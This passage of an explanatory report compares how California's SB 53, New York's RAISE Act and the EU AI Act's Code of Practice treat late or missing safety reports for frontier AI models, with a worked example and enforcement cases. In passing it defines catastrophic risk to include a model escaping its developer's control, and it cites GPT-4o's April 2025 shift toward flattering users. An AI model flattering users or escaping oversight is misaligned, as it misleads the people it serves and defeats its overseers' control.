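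A model that only the developer's own staff use does not count as deployed. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from public records requests.

A developer must have a transparency report on its website by the time it deploys a new frontier model. The same deadline applies when it deploys a model that it has "substantially modified". Every frontier developer has to give a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer, meaning one whose revenue together with its affiliates' exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also summarize:

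- its assessments of catastrophic risk under its own safety framework, and their results;
- how far outside evaluators were involved;
- what else it did to follow the framework for this model.

A California State Assembly analysis from September 2025 describes the shorter report as a less stringent version for companies below the revenue threshold. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI are very probably above it, since their affiliates' revenue counts. A system card or model card satisfies the law if it contains the required information.

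The required summaries could fit on a page or two, so a developer hardly needs weeks to write them.

The requirement also covers only catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A developer can therefore comply without reporting how often a model invents facts, flatters users or ignores a business's instructions.

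A developer may leave out information to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and keep the full version for five years. Like the exception in the Seoul commitments, this one doesn't allow a developer to publish nothing.

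#### Who decides what counts as a substantial change

The Legislature did not define "substantially modified", but a large developer has to explain in its published framework how it decides when a change is big enough to require a new report. How well the update reason holds up therefore depends on a rule the developer wrote for itself.

The law lets a large developer write a loose framework, but the developer must follow the framework it publishes, even when a launch is urgent. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its justification within 30 days. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it is complying, unless it made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

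A large developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty applies only to companies with revenue above $500 million, for which $1 million is a small sum.

### New York

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. The final text is in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. The section on reports takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Public.Law's copy, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*.

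New York's amended Act copies most of the California rules almost word for word. It has the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, the same definition of deployment with the same exception for evaluation, the same deadline for the report, and the same rules on redactions. A system card again counts as the report. A reason that fails in California will therefore very probably fail in New York.

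A few differences could matter for missing documents:

- The Act applies to frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York.
- The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, so a developer that is repeatedly late risks more than it would in California.
- Large developers must file a statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. It names the company's owners and contacts and has nothing to do with the model's safety.
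- The new office can make rules to implement the Act and may consider additional publication requirements.

The New York office's power to make rules may turn out to be the most important difference from California's law. In both states, each developer decides in its own framework what counts as a substantial modification, but the New York office might be able to set a common standard, such as a fixed increase in training computation since the last full report.

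### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that took more than 10^23 operations to train have transparency duties, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Above 10^25, the Act treats a model as posing systemic risk, and the developer must also assess and reduce that risk. CSET's examples of such models include GPT-4, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is apparently not covered in California, where the threshold is ten times higher.

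The higher European line creates a presumption that a developer may be able to contest. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice argue that the Act is mainly about capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be covered, and they warned that the 10^25 line could take in hundreds of models within a few years. They asked the European Commission to update the line and give developers a quick way to challenge the presumption. A developer could therefore argue in Europe that its model is not at the frontier, but it would have to persuade the Commission, not just tell a reporter.

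The duties began on 2 August 2025. Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, reports that the Commission's AI Office can enforce them a year later for new models and two years later for existing ones. Grok 4 was released in July 2025, so the office should not be able to enforce the duties against it until August 2027.

#### The Code of Practice

The Act gives little detail about what developers must do, so the Commission published a Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. The code is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply, according to *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins. A company that doesn't sign still has the same duties under the Act.

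The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a safety and security chapter that applies to models with systemic risk. Companies that sign the chapter agree to write a Model Report and give the AI Office access to it by the time they place a model on the market. The report must contain far more than California requires, including a detailed case for why the risks are acceptable, all relevant test results, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The AI Office normally receives the report unredacted.

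The Code is the only one of these texts that allows a late report. A company may deliver it up to 15 business days after release if the AI Office considers that the company is acting in good faith. The company must also send an interim report without delay, explaining why it judged the risks acceptable, how it made that decision, and whether the model changes the wider risk landscape.

Meta took 14 business days to publish its report on Muse Spark, so a gap of that length could fit within the 15 allowed. But the extra time is only for the report. The company must complete its full risk assessment, including its tests, before the model goes on the market.

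Under the Code, companies need to publish summaries of their Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and there is no deadline. A company could give the AI Office a complete report on launch day and publish nothing for months, or at all.

The Act's transparency duties partly fill this gap for businesses. Under the Code's transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025), developers give relevant documentation to firms that build the model into their own products, and to the AI Office on request. A bank building a chatbot on a model like GPT-4.1 would get some documentation, but its customers would not.

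#### Similar models and updates

The Code relaxes some requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model whose safety the company has already established. The company doesn't have to publish a summary for the new model or send the AI Office an update every six months, as it otherwise would for its most capable models. It must still send the AI Office a Model Report explaining how both models meet the criteria, although one report can cover several models if their risk assessments make sense only together.

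This is a sensible way to treat variants, since the regulator can check the comparison. But it leaves the public with the least information when a developer asks people to rely on an older card.

For updates, the Code's test is whether a change seriously weakens the company's earlier case that the risks are acceptable. Examples include material changes in what a model can do or tends to do, whether from further training, new tools or more computation when answering. The computation example would cover a mode like Google's Deep Think, and the mention of tendencies could cover a change like GPT-4o's shift toward flattery in April 2025. If a deliberate change does weaken the case that much, the company must finish a new assessment and update its report before releasing the new version.

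The Code gives limited access as an example of a safeguard, alongside filters and training a model to refuse requests. A company could cite a vetted release as a reason its risks are acceptable, but that argument belongs in the report. It is less certain whether a small, closed release counts as placing a model on the market, since the Code uses the Act's definition of that phrase. A commercial release to hundreds of European firms probably would count.

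### The five reasons under each text

The table shows how the texts, as of late 2026, treat each reason. "Partly accepted" means that a text accepts the reason under some conditions.

| Reason | California, SB 53 (in force since 1 January 2026) | EU, AI Act (duties since 2 August 2025) and Code (10 July 2025) | New York, RAISE Act (in force from 1 January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental or preview | Rejected: any release to a third party for use counts, §22757.11(e)(1) | Rejected: report due before the model goes on the market, Commitment 7 | Rejected: §1420(5)(a) |
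| Limited access | Partly accepted: only if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, §22757.11(e)(2) | Unclear: depends on "placing on the market", Commitment 7; vetted access is a safeguard, Measure 5.1 | Partly accepted: §1420(5)(b) |
| Not at the frontier | Partly accepted: only at or below 10^26 operations, §22757.11(i) | Partly accepted: below the Act's 10^25 line, or if the company rebuts the presumption | Partly accepted: §1420(9) |
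| Update or variant | Partly accepted: the developer's framework decides, §22757.12(a)(6) and (c) | Partly accepted: if the earlier case for safety still holds, Measure 7.6; no public summary for similarly safe models, Measure 10.2 | Partly accepted: §1421(1)(f) and (3) |
| Report to come later | Rejected: §22757.12(c) | Partly accepted: up to 15 business days for the AI Office's copy, Measure 7.7 | Rejected: §1421(3) |

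Calling a release a preview is the weakest reason under the law, because none of the texts exempts previews. California's exception for evaluation depends on the main purpose of the access. A developer might try to claim it for an experimental release because it wants feedback, but people who pay for a model are mostly paying to use it.

The frontier reason is now true or false depending on whether the developer used more than 10^26 operations, which wasn't the case when OpenAI used it for GPT-4.1. The European Code's only exemption based on comparing models is from its security commitment, which doesn't apply to a model weaker than one anyone can download. The commitment to write a Model Report has no such exemption.

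### An example: a fine-tuned preview

Suppose that in March 2027 a large developer opens a preview to all its paying users in California, New York and the EU. The preview is a fine-tuned version of a model whose full system card the developer has already published. The original training took 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and the fine-tuning added 0.1 × 10^26.

In California, the total of 1.3 × 10^26 operations is above the threshold, so this is a frontier model. Paying users are third parties, so the developer is deploying it, even if it calls the release a preview. Whether the preview is a substantially modified version of the old model depends on the developer's own framework. If the framework requires a new report after a material gain in capability, and the preview shows such a gain, the developer must publish the report by launch day. A short addendum is enough if it contains all the required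 summaries. If the preview doesn't meet the framework's standard for a new report, the old model card is enough.

The answer is different if the original model took only 0.95 × 10^26 operations. The fine-tuning then brings the total to 1.05 × 10^26, and the preview becomes the first version of this model above the 10^26 threshold. The developer probably can't call it a modified version of an existing frontier model, because the earlier one wasn't a frontier model. The developer would have to produce a report for a new model, even if the change looked small to users.

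The result would be the same in New York, for the same reasons. The developer would also need a current disclosure statement on file with the new office. If it had already been penalized for a late report, it could face the higher penalty.

Both versions were trained with well over 10^25 floating-point operations, so the EU's systemic-risk duties apply to both. If the developer has signed the Code, it has to decide whether the fine-tuning seriously weakens its earlier case for safety. If so, it must finish a new assessment and update its Model Report before launch, then give the AI Office access to the updated report within five business days of approving it. That deadline might be extended to 15 business days on the usual conditions. If the earlier case still holds, the developer can launch without a new report, though it may owe one of its six-monthly updates later.

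The public might get a report in California because the change is substantial under the developer's framework, while in Europe only the AI Office sees one. If the developer published the Californian report on its website, Europeans could read it too.

### Complaints and enforcement

There seem to be no public enforcement actions or formal complaints under SB 53 or the AI Act over a missing or late safety document. New York can't bring an enforcement action until 2027.

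The best-known accusation under SB 53 concerns a model that had a system card. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that if OpenAI's rules were unclear, the company should have clarified them before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets", since the law only requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice, describe it honestly and follow it.

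The accusation was thus that OpenAI had not followed its framework. The Attorney General's office told Fortune only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, and an investigation was then only a possibility. It is unclear whether the state has acted since.

Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman, which Fortune (2026) reported on 1 June, alleges that the company concealed serious risks and ignored safety warnings while it marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children. The lawsuit may matter more to OpenAI than a late card would, but it also doesn't test any of the five reasons.

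In 2026, Muse Spark, Grok 4.5, Gemini 4 Argon and Google's upgrade to Gemini 3 Deep Think all seem to have come out between 6 and 20 days before their main safety documents. If these models took more than 10^26 operations to train, SB 53 required summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments on the day of release. Even then, the delays wouldn't prove a violation. Meta published some of its conclusions about Muse Spark in its launch-day post and might argue that this was a sufficient summary, and Google might argue that Argon's partners were evaluating it.

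Outsiders would struggle to prompt such a case because they usually can't tell whether a model is above the threshold. In Europe, a late Model Report would be a matter between the company and the AI Office.

Employees are better placed to notice a violation. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing staff who work on serious safety risks if they report a suspected breach to the Attorney General or federal authorities. Large developers must also let those staff report concerns anonymously inside the company. A safety researcher who knew that the company had released a model above the threshold without a report could tell the state.
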